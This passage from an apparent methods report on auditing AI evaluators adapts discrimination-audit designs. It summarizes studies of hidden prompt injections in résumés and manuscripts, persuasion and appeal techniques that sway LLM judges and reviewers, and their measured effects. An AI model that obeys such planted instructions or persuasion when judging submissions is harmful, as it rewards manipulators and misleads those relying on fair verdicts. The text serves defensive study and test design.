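The share of firms that asked for certified identification fell by 4.7 percentage points, a statistically significant drop. Findley and colleagues conclude that a significant proportion of firms can be bribed. But the share that offered a company with no identification at all also fell, though not significantly. Most of the drop in requests for certified identification corresponds to a rise in the number of firms that did not reply, some of which may have found the offer suspicious. The table therefore shows that the offer made firms less likely to ask for certified identification, but not that it made them more likely to provide a company without any. An audit of an AI evaluator that can accept, reject or refer a submission to a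 person faces the same problem, so researchers have to define what counts as successful manipulation before they see the results.

*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) tested statements about consequences more directly, using emails to 1,639 firms in 176 countries. Some emails mentioned that breaking the identification rules could bring legal penalties, but still asked to avoid disclosure. Across all countries, full compliance was 19.5 percent after the control email and 16.4 percent after the warning, a difference that could be due to chance. In tax havens, it fell from 39.8 to 23.6 percent. In the rich countries of the OECD, it rose from 14.1 to 18.7 percent, which could also be due to chance. Because an overall figure can hide a strong reaction like the one in tax havens, auditors of AI evaluators should examine results separately by model and type of document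 before they report that a manipulation has no effect.

To test a different aspect of integrity, the journalist John Bohannon sent 304 versions of a fake paper on a cancer drug to open-access journals, which make articles free to read and usually charge the author (*Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*, Science, 2013). A computer program changed the molecule, the lichen it came from and the type of cancer cell, but the data and errors stayed the same. The main graph showed the same effect at every dose, although its caption described an effect that grew with the dose. The untreated cells had not received the alcohol in which the drug was dissolved, so the alcohol could explain the whole result.

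By the time of publication, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. The other 49 were defunct or still considering it. Of the 106 journals that showed signs of having reviewed the paper, 70 percent accepted it. Only 36 of the 304 submissions drew comments on any of the paper's scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway.

Bohannon sent no sound version of the paper, so his results give an acceptance rate for bad work but can't show whether journals accept good work more often. They also include no subscription journals, as Björn Brembs pointed out the next day, so they can't show that open-access journals are worse. Audits of AI evaluators need sound versions too, because an evaluator that accepts everything has a manipulation susceptibility of zero, since no added text can change its verdict. To show integrity, an audit needs pairs that differ in merit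 as well as pairs that differ in manipulation, and the evaluator should respond only to merit.

Hakan Arslan, the editor of one journal that accepted the paper, told Bohannon that the problem was a breakdown in trust, not a failure of peer review, because the journal assumes that authors supply correct information. This defense would work for plausible invented data, but not for a graph that contradicts its own caption, which a reviewer could have noticed without trusting the authors.

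### Choosing which manipulations to send

An auditor could try an unlimited number of manipulations. One way to choose among them is to copy what submitters already do, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to find names that real people have. For hiring, the best evidence of what submitters do comes from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ for text that software would extract but a human reader would not see.

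Their detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1 percent. The rate was 1.19 percent among 83,277 résumés from July 2024 to November 2025 and 0.91 percent among 113,405 résumés that went back to 2019. Most of the flagged résumés (90.5 percent in the first group and 95.7 percent in the second) contained only hidden professional content, such as lists of skills, work experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. The rest, about 139 résumés or one in 1,400 of all those checked, contained explicit instructions to the evaluator.

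Zhang and colleagues call the 1 percent figure a lower bound because their detector may miss some cases, but their own checks leave this uncertain. In a subset of 62,029 résumés, the detector flagged 793, of which they estimate 683 were real cases. A second detector found 41 real cases that the first had missed, which makes about 724 in total, fewer than the 793 flagged. They also inspected 100 résumés that both detectors had passed and found nothing hidden, but a sample that small can't rule out a rate of up to about 3 percent among such résumés. The true figure could therefore be slightly below 1 percent or several times higher.

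The practice is also older than AI screening by language models. Among the résumés that went back to 2019, the rate stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 percent until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2 percent in 2024, and fell to 0.67 percent in the second half of 2025. The early cases were mostly hidden keywords, probably meant for simpler software that searched for matching terms. Zhang and colleagues suggest that keywords remain popular because many screening systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education. This step may drop a stray command, but it puts an extra skill into the field that the system scores.

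An audit that tests only commands would therefore miss more than nine-tenths of the hidden text that applicants use. An evaluator could ignore every command and still advance applicants who list skills they lack. Defenses have a similar gap. Two widely used detectors, built mainly to find explicit instructions, caught only 5 and 7 percent of the manipulated résumés in a test by Zhang and colleagues.

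The damage a manipulation does depends on both how common it is and how well it works. Zhang and colleagues had no data on hiring decisions and did not test whether the hidden text worked. Suppose that commands raise an applicant's chance of advancing by 50 percentage points and hidden professional content raises it by 5. At the rates they found, commands would then produce about 3.5 undeserved advances per 10,000 applications and hidden content about 4.8. An audit should include both, because commands would do almost as much damage despite being rarer.

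Some applicants may use hidden text to list skills they really have, and crediting those skills would not be a mistake about merit. Auditors who copy these résumés therefore have to decide what the fictitious applicant can do, and record separately whether the text is false and whether a human reader can see it.

Auditors need several wordings of each kind of manipulation. Hwang and colleagues wrote five templates for every persuasion technique. With only one wording, an apparent effect of flattery might come from the particular sentence, just as an audit with one Black and one white name could not separate race from anything else those two names suggest. Auditors should also test some combinations, because Hwang and colleagues found that several techniques together had a stronger effect than one. Auditors should fix the list of manipulations and the main comparisons in advance, as Allred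 and colleagues did by registering their design and analysis plan before the experiment, so that they cannot keep adding manipulations until one appears to work.

### The average attempt and the best attempt

Averaging over names makes sense because applicants rarely choose their names to suit an employer. Submitters, however, can choose the manipulation that works best, so an average over manipulations is harder to interpret. Suppose an auditor tests 20 manipulations, of which 19 have no effect and one raises the chance of acceptance by 40 percentage points. The average effect is 2 points, but if submitters discover the successful manipulation and share it, those who use it will gain 40 points.

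The relevant figure depends on how much submitters can learn. An applicant who sends one résumé and never sees a score cannot search for the best wording, so an average weighted by the wordings applicants actually use describes the current situation fairly well. Someone who can query the same model privately may try hundreds of wordings before submitting. A wording that works at one employer can also work at others that share the same evaluator, as pymetrics' clients did.

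Findley and colleagues expressed the value of persistence with what they called the Dodgy Shopping Count, the average number of firms a customer would have to approach to get a company without showing any identification. If each approach succeeds with probability p, the count is 1/p. After the control email p was 8.68 percent, which gives a count of 11.5. The chance that at least one of k independent approaches succeeds is

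1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The expression in brackets is the chance that one approach fails, and raising it to the power k gives the chance that all k approaches fail. More than nine in ten firms do not offer such a company, but the chance that a customer who writes to ten firms finds at least one that does is 1 − 0.9132¹⁰, or about 60 percent.

Independence is a reasonable assumption for firms picked at random from a long list, but much less so for 20 manipulations of one document sent to one AI evaluator, because the attempts share the same document and model. Suppose that 10 percent of documents are close to acceptance and each manipulation has a 50 percent chance of getting them accepted, while the other 90 percent are so weak that no manipulation works. The average success rate is 5 percent, and the formula predicts that at least one of 20 attempts will succeed for 64 percent of documents. The true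 figure is about 10 percent, because extra attempts don't help the weak documents.

Attempts can also fail together when one filter blocks every variation on the same idea. But a submitter who sees the score after each attempt can improve the next one, so p rises during the search and the formula's answer may be too low. If the evaluator's operator notices repeated attempts and blocks the submitter, p falls to zero.

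Auditors can avoid the assumption by sending every manipulation with every base document and counting the documents for which at least one succeeded. Random variation inflates this count. If an unchanged weak document has a 2 percent chance of acceptance each time, it has a 33 percent chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of being accepted at least once in 20 submissions. The fair comparison is therefore with the same document submitted 20 times unchanged.

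The highest measured effect has a similar bias. If 20 manipulations have no effect and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point, the largest of the 20 estimates will average about 1.9 points. Researchers should retest the manipulation with the largest estimate on new documents before they report its effect. Even then, the result is only a lower bound on the worst case, since a determined submitter may find a manipulation that the researchers never tried.

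## What paired tests of manipulation have found

In published experiments, the effects of attempts to influence AI evaluators have ranged from none to reversing nearly every verdict. The models and manipulations differed, but so did the comparisons researchers made. A score can also change because of random variation or because a document contains an extra sentence, regardless of its content.

### Persuasion added to wrong answers

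Hwang and colleagues tested their seven persuasion techniques on 14 models acting as judges, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and open models of many sizes from the Qwen and Llama families. The newest model dates from April 2025. GPT-4o wrote solutions to up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics problem sets and put a deliberate error in each one. The judges scored every solution from 0 to 5, with and without the persuasive text. The table shows the published score changes for four of the judges, averaged over the six problem sets.

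| Technique (average change in score, percent) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implying past approval of similar work | +4.9 | +2.4 | +4.0 | +1.7 |
| Asking the judge to reciprocate effort | +2.6 | +2.1 | +2.6 | +1.6 |
| Suggesting that a logical judge will agree | +4.6 | +1.5 | +1.1 | −0.1 |
| Claiming an expert's approval | +4.6 | +1.4 | +0.9 | −1.0 |
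| Flattery | +0.5 | +1.1 | +0.9 | −1.1 |
| Claiming that most people agree | +0.6 | +1.4 | −0.4 | −4.5 |
| Appealing for pity | −1.2 | +0.8 | −1.7 | −1.8 |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that all 14 judges are vulnerable, but GPT-4o's average score fell in 28 of the 42 combinations of technique and problem set, and the mean change was −0.7 percent. The increases they cite for GPT-4o reach 4.2 percent, or about 0.13 points on the five-point scale, and a few of the 42 results would be positive by chance.

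Their ranking of the techniques has a similar problem. It averages only the cases in which the score rose, so even a technique that does nothing would have a positive average. They report that claims of majority agreement raised the score by 1.4 percent, but when the other cases are included, the average is a fall of 0.7 percent. The evidence is much better for implying past approval, which raised the score in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and problem set, and for asking for reciprocity, which raised it in 23.

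Pairs of techniques had larger effects. Combining implied past approval with the suggestion that a logical judge will agree raised Qwen2.5 14B's scores by 5.8 to 10.6 percent. When the same model chose between two solutions to each of 100 problems, implied past approval raised one side's wins from 36 to 42 percent. The other side's wins fell only from 41 to 40.5 percent, so nearly all the gain came from ties. An instruction to ignore persuasion helped against some techniques but not others, and asking the judge to reason first tended to increase the effect.

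The comparison version had no placebo text (neutral text of the same length), so some of the increase may come from the extra words. The experiment also included no correct solutions. Persuasive text might raise a judge's marks for correct solutions as well as wrong ones, which would make the judge more generous but no worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* describes an October 2026 experiment in which 14 judges, including newer models such as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Pro, assessed answers to 180 questions about images. Of these answers, 96 were wrong and 84 were right. The judges saw each answer alone, with an ordinary explanation, and with arguments based on 41 persuasion techniques. The controls were empty filler written like an explanation and an explanation taken from a different question.

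On average, the judges rejected 42.4 percent of wrong answers that appeared alone, 29.7 percent of those with an ordinary explanation and 29.9 percent of those with a persuasive argument. Adding filler raised the rejection rate slightly, and adding an explanation from another question raised it much more. Extra text therefore raised acceptance only when it seemed to support the answer.

The judges also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6 percent with an ordinary explanation compared with 23.3 percent without. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates the ability to tell right from wrong from a general willingness to accept:

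discriminability = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

Here z converts a share into the number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve below which that share lies. The average shares give 0.54 without an explanation and 0.61 with one, so the judges told right from wrong about as well with an explanation as without one, but accepted more of both.

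The newest models did not all respond to persuasion in the same way. GPT-5.4 rejected 35.4 percent of wrong answers presented alone and 28.5 percent of those presented with persuasion. With persuasion, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose slightly, from 61.5 to 64.6 percent, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 28.1 to 39.3 percent. However, explanations did mislead Luna on a second set of images.

### Telling the judge what its verdict will cause

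In an April 2026 experiment, Gupta and colleagues used three open models as judges: Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The base documents were 1,520 fixed responses to prompts from HarmBench and WildGuard, which contain requests for harmful material, and MT-Bench, which contains ordinary questions. The responses were split equally among sound answers, subtly flawed or harmful answers, refusals and openly harmful answers. The judges labeled each response safe or unsafe under a one-line neutral instruction, then again with an added statement about the evaluated model's retraining, shutdown or release.

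The largest effect that Gupta and colleagues emphasize was in DeepSeek-R1, which labeled 33.1 percent of subtly harmful HarmBench responses unsafe under the neutral instruction and 23.3 percent after the statement about release. Most effects were much smaller. The researchers put the average shift for each pairing of judge and statement between −2.2 and −3.5 percentage points, but averaging their detailed results for HarmBench and WildGuard gives nine averages between −0.3 and −2.6 points.

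The leniency also depends heavily on the collection. For HarmBench, the share of responses labeled unsafe fell in 30 of 36 comparisons and rose in three. For WildGuard, it fell in 16, rose in 13 and stayed the same in seven. The researchers' significance test counts unchanged results as lenient, which makes the pattern look more uniform than it is. On MT-Bench, the judges became stricter toward refusals in all nine comparisons, though each of DeepSeek-R1's figures there is based on only 9 to 13 verdicts.

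Gupta and colleagues did not repeat the neutral condition, even though they ran DeepSeek-R1 at a setting that makes its answers vary. They also did not try an irrelevant statement of similar length. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) shows why that matters. Five small open models judged pairs of answers from the same model, with and without irrelevant labels. With ordinary prompting, four of the judges moved 18 to 49 percent of their verdicts toward the side the label favored. The fifth moved toward calling a tie.

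DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before the verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of these texts for keywords and found no mention of the consequences. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal the bias. But the keywords included common words such as "consequence" and "production", which should turn up now and then in any discussion of harmful requests, so a count of zero may mean that the search failed.

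### Arguing with the judge after the verdict

Someone can also try to manipulate an evaluator after it gives its verdict, for instance in an appeal. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini choose the better of two answers to each of 100 general questions. The researchers then challenged the choice by expressing doubt, citing experts who disagreed, or giving reasons for one of the answers.

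Their experiment has two controls that Gupta and colleagues' lacks. Sending the identical request again changed 2 of 200 verdicts, and asking the judge in neutral terms to reconsider changed none. In the first run, every challenge argued for the answer the judge had rejected, and the judges reversed 49 percent of their verdicts. Challenges that cited experts reversed 74 percent. A judge whose verdicts almost never change without an objection can therefore still reverse many of them when challenged.

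This run cannot show whether the judges followed the argument or backed down, because any reversal moved them to the answer the challenge favored. In a second run, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer each challenge would favor without regard to the judge's verdict, so about half of the challenges supported what the judge had already said. The judges reversed 19.4 percent of their verdicts. They ended up with the favored answer 49.4 percent of the time, compared with 51.3 percent after the neutral request.

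These figures allow a rough estimate of how the judges reacted to each kind of challenge. Let p be the reversal rate when the challenge opposed the verdict and q the rate when it supported the verdict. If the neutral request changed nothing, as in the first run, then:

- all reversals: 0.487p + 0.513q = 0.194
- verdicts ending on the favored side: 0.487p + 0.513(1 − q) = 0.494

The solution is p ≈ 0.18 and q ≈ 0.21. The judges were about as likely to abandon a verdict when the challenge agreed with it as when the challenge opposed it, so someone who wanted a particular result would have gained nothing on average by challenging them. The 18 percent rate for opposing challenges is also far below the 49 percent in the first run, where every challenge opposed the verdict, so something besides the choice of favored answer probably differed between the two runs.

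The challenges that cited experts also reduced accuracy more in the first run than in the second. Agreement with human preferences fell from 67 to 48 percent in the first run and from 63.7 to 60.5 percent in the second.

### Hidden instructions in manuscripts

In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 such papers on the preprint server arXiv. Ten contained only a demand for a positive review, three contained an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained a detailed outline of the strengths to praise and the trivial weaknesses to mention. The same searches found nothing on four other preprint servers.

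Lin calls the 18 papers a lower bound, because authors could insert an instruction for the review and remove it before posting the paper publicly. The search looked for commands, and all 18 papers contained them. Authors may also be hiding other kinds of text that such a search would miss. In résumés, more than nine-tenths of the hidden text that Zhang and colleagues found consisted of skills and experience rather than commands.

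Some people defend the practice as a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin objects that all of these instructions benefited the author, when an instruction that did not would have worked just as well as a trap.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) tested whether such instructions work by having ten models review 1,000 papers submitted in 2024 to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Each model reviewed every paper without an added instruction, with one asking for high scores, and with one asking for low scores. The outcome was the share of papers rated at least "borderline accept". Human reviewers gave such ratings 43 percent of the time.

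| Model | No instruction | Asks for high scores | Asks for low scores | Ratings not on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 94% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% | 56% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% | 7% |
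| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% | 56% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12% | 14% | 17% | 60% |

GPT-5 mini gives the clearest evidence that a favorable instruction works, because it accepted only about half of the papers without one. Most of the other models already accepted nearly everything, which left little room for an increase. For those models, the instruction asking for low scores is more informative. It cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate from 94 percent to zero, a drop far too large to be explained by random variation.

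The planted instructions barely changed the last three models' ratings, but this may not reflect good judgment. These models also gave most papers a rating that is not on the conference's scale, typically a 4. Keuper suggests that models that follow instructions precisely may be easier to manipulate. A model that ignores the rating scale may also ignore a planted command because it follows instructions poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only partly fits this explanation, since it often gave ratings that were not on the scale but still responded strongly to the unfavorable instruction.

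Keuper put the instruction directly into the text given to the model. In practice, software first extracts a manuscript's text, and in a separate check, programs that read an image of each page did not pick up text invisible to a human reader. The table therefore shows the effect of an instruction that reaches the model, which overstates the risk for a journal whose software removes it.

What a reviewer asks the model to do may also affect whether manipulation works. In Lin's informal test, a hidden instruction made no difference when the user explicitly asked for criticism. Keuper's prompt told the models that the conference accepts fewer than a quarter of submissions, but hidden instructions still influenced most of them.

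*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 898 accepted and rejected papers from three machine learning conferences. It compared each model's review of the clean paper with its review of a copy containing a hidden instruction. The instruction raised a substantial fraction of lower-scoring papers to 8 or more out of 10. Its success varied sharply between model families, so newer models are not safe as a group.

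Li and colleagues measured these effects only on papers that had scored below 8 without the instruction. If scores vary at random, some of those papers scored low by chance and would score higher in a second review even without the instruction. The researchers set the models' temperature to zero, which reduces this variation but doesn't always eliminate it. Reviewing the same papers again without the instruction would have shown how many reach 8 on a second try.

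### Manipulations that failed, and changes that should not matter

An evaluator that is given the correct answer may be harder to mislead. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models that compared a written answer with a reference answer: GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B also answered 3,565 questions from two difficult academic tests.

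Each examinee answered normally and then in three manipulative ways: padding the answer, hedging between several answers when unsure, and giving the correct answer first but contradicting it later. For the contradictory version, the researchers gave the examinee the answer choices. The evaluators marked each answer right or wrong, or scored it from 0 to 1.

The researchers had expected padded and hedged answers to score higher, but manipulation generally lowered the average score. They note one exception on one of the tests, for Gemma-2-2B, a model that sometimes marked every answer correct. The detailed results for hedging are more mixed. With right-or-wrong marking, its effect ranged from −0.66 to +0.30 standard deviations. On the 0-to-1 scale, hedged answers by Qwen2.5-7B scored slightly higher than its normal answers in seven of eight comparisons, by at most 0.22 standard deviations.

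Khatore and colleagues also report an attack success rate, the share of questions on which the manipulated answer scored higher than the normal one. On the 0-to-1 scale, it reached 49 percent in a comparison where the average score rose by only 0.06 standard deviations. Like the gross measure in housing tests, this rate ignores cases that went the other way, so the 49 percent alone would make the evaluator look highly susceptible.

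The examinees wrote a new answer each time, so the two versions can differ in merit as well as in manipulation. In one published example, the normal answer gives the exact ratio between two sets of wavelengths. The hedged answer says only that one set is shorter, often by a factor related to the square of the atomic number, so a lower mark is reasonable. The experiment shows that these strategies are poor ways to earn marks from an evaluator with a reference answer, but it doesn't separate the effect of manipulation from that of merit. It also doesn't contradict the findings of Hwang and colleagues, who tested persuasive sentences on judges that had to work out for themselves whether a solution was right.

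*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested changes that should have no effect. The harness is free software from the research organization RAND that rewrites responses and checks whether a judge still gives the expected verdict. The judges in the tests below were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. They scored student essays from 1 to 6 and gave yes-or-no verdicts on responses from HarmBench and from FORTRESS, a collection about national security risks. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected verdict, averaged over the four.

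| Change to the response | Essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical copies) | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Different spacing or indentation (three versions) | 35–53% | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer, with the same content | 43% | 77% | 65% |
| Rewritten to reverse the correct verdict | not tested | 63% | 50% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that judges are more sensitive to formatting than to paraphrasing. This is doubtful for the essays, because the judges did no better on identical copies (first row) than on most of the reformatted ones. Without that row, the 43 percent for longer essays would look like evidence that length misleads the judges. The drop from 83 to 65 percent on FORTRESS is more suggestive, but most tests used only about ten responses, so a single response changes one judge's result by about 10 points.

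The last row covers changes in merit. On FORTRESS, the judges gave the correct verdict only half the time after a response had become clearly better or worse.

### Which results can be compared

The table groups the studies by the controls they used.

| Control | What it helps rule out | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Same document without the treatment | Differences in merit | Hwang and colleagues; Gupta and colleagues; Keuper; Li and colleagues; Dutta and Moharir; *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* |
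| New answer to the same question | Differences between questions, but not in merit | Khatore and colleagues |
| Identical request repeated and compared | Random variation | Dutta and Moharir; Dev and colleagues |
| Neutral or irrelevant text | Effects of any added text | Dutta and Moharir; *Faithful or Fabricated?*; *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* |
| Text that pushes the other way | A change that occurs whatever the text asks for | Keuper; Dutta and Moharir |
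| Separate results for good and bad work | General leniency mistaken for failure to notice errors | Gupta and colleagues; *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* |

Comparisons within a study are the safest. The ten models in Keuper's study reviewed the same papers with the same instructions, so GPT-5 mini was more susceptible than Llama 3.1 in that setting. Hwang and colleagues applied every technique to the same solutions, so readers can rank the techniques for a given judge, though small differences may be noise.

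The studies use different units to measure effects. Hwang and colleagues report the percentage change in an average score, Keuper the share of papers accepted, and Dutta and Moharir the share of verdicts reversed. A command raised GPT-5 mini's acceptance rate by 46 points, while persuasion rarely raised a score by more than 5 percent. Commands may work far better than persuasion, but these results don't establish that, because the models, documents and outcomes all differed. A small rise in scores can also change many verdicts if many submissions lie just below the pass mark. To settle the question, researchers would have to add both kinds of text to the same documents and send them to the same models.

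These studies also don't show whether evaluators are becoming harder to manipulate. Hwang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on mathematics, and the newer experiments tested GPT-5.4 on images and research papers. Persuasion slightly lowered the scores GPT-4o gave on average, whereas it led GPT-5.4 to accept more wrong answers, but this difference could be due to the change of task.

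## Matching: keeping everything else equal

Several of the experiments described above compared a document containing a manipulation with the same document without it. The manipulated version is longer and may contain words that the evaluator rewards, so its length or wording, rather than the attempt at influence, could explain a better verdict. Critics of employer audits made a similar objection about applicants who differ in more than race.

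### The part of the difference that matching leaves

Neumark states the objection as an equation. Suppose an employer offers each applicant a wage equal to the applicant's expected productivity, plus an adjustment γ if the applicant is Black. If the employer discriminates against Black applicants, γ is negative. Productivity has three parts: βX comes from the traits that the researchers made equal, U from traits they did not control, and F from the firm. In slightly simplified notation, the average offers are:

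- Black applicant: βX + E(U_B) + F + γ
- white applicant: βX + E(U_W) + F

E(U_B) and E(U_W) are the averages of the uncontrolled traits for Black and white applicants. Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

measured difference = γ + E(U_B) − E(U_W)

The term βX cancels because the researchers matched those traits, and F cancels because both applicants went to the same firm. The test therefore measures discrimination correctly only if the uncontrolled traits have the same average in both groups.

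Suppose the white actors in an audit are slightly better at interviewing than the Black actors, and employers value the difference at 50 cents an hour. A fair employer will offer the Black actors 50 cents less, and the audit will find discrimination that doesn't exist. If the Black actors are better by the same amount, the audit will miss real discrimination of 50 cents an hour. Heckman (1998) warns in *Detecting Discrimination* that audits can err in both directions because they rely on unverified assumptions about such traits. Sending the same actors to more employers doesn't help, since the difference affects every test.

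Careful matching can make a small remaining difference matter more. Heckman and Siegelman showed that traits only weakly related to productivity can cause a large bias when applicants are otherwise alike. An employer who meets two people with the same degree and experience has little except their manner to base a choice on.

When actors play the applicants, U includes any difference in manner that training didn't remove or that the testers' own expectations caused. A written application contains only what the researchers put in it, but employers can still guess at what it leaves out, so in a correspondence audit U stands for their assumptions about each group. American law does not allow employers to act on such assumptions, so Neumark regards the whole measured difference as discrimination in the legal sense. The measurement doesn't separate dislike from guesswork, although a more detailed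 application leaves employers less to guess.

Identical details can also mean different things for different applicants. If researchers give a 60-year-old and a 30-year-old the same few years of experience, employers may wonder what the older applicant did for the other decades.

### Names and information equivalence

Even when applications differ only in the name, employers may infer more than race from it. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) asked 7,881 people in the United States what race they associated with first names taken mostly from New York birth records. About 92 percent of the children named DaQuan had Black mothers, as did about the same share of those named Jabari. But only 13 percent of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 57 percent of those who chose Jabari.

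Respondents recognized Black names as Black 91.8 percent of the time if the names came from the quarter with the least educated mothers, but only 59.5 percent if they came from the quarter with the most educated mothers. Researchers who choose names with the clearest racial signal will therefore tend to choose names associated with less education. If they choose names common among educated mothers, many employers will not recognize the names as Black.

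Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, asked 11,530 people about 1,000 full names. Respondents thought that people with Black or Hispanic names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with white names. In one of the five surveys, respondents were also told the person's degree. They still placed people with Black names in a lower class, and a smaller gap remained even when the degree came from an Ivy League university.

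These results weaken Bertrand and Mullainathan's check, which compared callbacks with the actual education of mothers who chose each name. Employers act on what they believe about a name, which may differ from the birth records. However, the surveys asked people directly about class, and a recruiter skimming résumés may never think about class.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Crabtree and colleagues point out that employers may discriminate partly because they associate Black applicants with poverty. If so, removing the class signal would remove part of the discrimination. A researcher who wants the effect of race alone would need names that suggest the same class, and should test them on people beforehand.

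Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give a general condition for isolating one fact. Two versions of a description have information equivalence if they lead readers to the same beliefs about everything except the fact of interest. If Z is the version a reader sees and B is the reader's belief about some background feature, then:

B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0) for every reader

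Their main example is an experiment on whether people would support attacking a country that is developing nuclear weapons. Some respondents read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. The word "democracy" also makes people think the country is more likely to be in Europe, so a difference in support could come from beliefs about location.

Researchers can check for this by asking respondents about background features that should be the same in both versions. Dafoe and colleagues also tried three remedies. Asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract did not work. Stating background details helped with beliefs about those details and closely related ones. Writing a scenario in which chance determined the fact of interest tended to reduce the differences in all background beliefs, though it raised other problems.

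Auditors of AI evaluators can run the same check by asking the evaluator, in separate requests, what it infers about an applicant's education or experience from each version. The answers are only a guide, since a model may give an opinion on request that plays no part in its verdict. Auditors can also state more details in the base document. The third remedy is of little use for manipulation, because an evaluator told that the flattery was added at random no longer has reason to attribute it to the submitter.

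An organization that only wants to know whether flattery can improve a verdict does not need information equivalence, because the submitter benefits even if flattery raises the score by making the writer seem experienced. Information equivalence matters to a researcher who claims that the evaluator responds to the flattery itself, or who wants to remove the cause of the higher score.

### Placebo text

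Adding text to a document makes the document longer. The added text also has a tone and a position, perhaps at the end, where the evaluator reads it just before giving its verdict, and it may repeat keywords from a job advertisement. Any of these differences could change the verdict, even if the text contains no attempt to influence the evaluator.

Placebo text, which is neutral text of the same length and position, allows researchers to subtract these effects. Let V₀ be the average verdict on unchanged documents. Suppose that adding any text of this kind changes the verdict by a, and that the attempt at influence changes it by a further g. Then:

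- with placebo text: V_P = V₀ + a
- with the manipulation: V_M = V₀ + a + g

Comparing the manipulated version with the unchanged one gives V_M − V₀ = a + g, where g is the effect of interest and a is an unwanted difference. Neumark's equation has the same form. Comparing the manipulated version with the placebo version gives V_M − V_P = g, but only if the placebo and the manipulation have the same a.

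The table gives an invented example in which two evaluators each judge 1,000 documents in three versions.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged version accepted | 20% | 20% |
| Placebo version accepted | 26% | 14% |
| Manipulated version accepted | 29% | 20% |
| Manipulated minus unchanged (a + g) | +9 points | 0 |
| Placebo minus unchanged (a) | +6 points | −6 points |
| Manipulated minus placebo (g) | +3 points | +6 points |

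Two-thirds of the increase for A comes from the added length. Extra text lowers B's scores, but the content of the manipulation raises them more than it raises A's. A submitter gains nothing by adding the manipulation to a document for B, but could gain 6 points by using it to replace a neutral sentence of the same length. Without the placebo, an auditor would conclude that A is susceptible and B is safe. Auditors should therefore keep all three versions. Comparing the manipulated version with the unchanged one measures the submitter's total gain, and comparing it with the placebo measures the effect of the content alone.

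Real evaluators differ in how they respond to neutral text. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested a scoring system based on a language model by lengthening people's written responses to scenarios. Adding a sentence that named the skill under test made responses 14 percent longer on average, and restating the scenario made them 77 percent longer, but neither had any real effect on scores. Duplicating the response lowered scores, while adding new, meaningful content raised them. An audit of this system could therefore use a restated scenario as a placebo, but not a duplicated response.

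Even irrelevant text can have a large effect. *Faithful or Fabricated?* found that the meaningless labels changed up to 49 percent of verdicts under ordinary prompting. Under a second prompting method, they changed 56 to 69 percent for four of the five judges, and under a third, no more than about 1 percent. A placebo that has no effect under one set of instructions may therefore have a large one under another. Researchers should write many placebos and average over them, so that the result doesn't depend on the unusual effect of a single sentence.

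They also have to decide how closely the placebo should resemble the manipulation, because every feature the two share drops out of the comparison.

| Comparison version | What the difference still includes |
|---|---|
| Unchanged document | Length, position, keywords, tone and the attempt at influence |
| Neutral text of the same length in the same place | Keywords, tone and the attempt at influence |
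| The same, with the manipulation's keywords | Tone and the attempt at influence |
| The same, with its keywords and tone | The attempt at influence alone |

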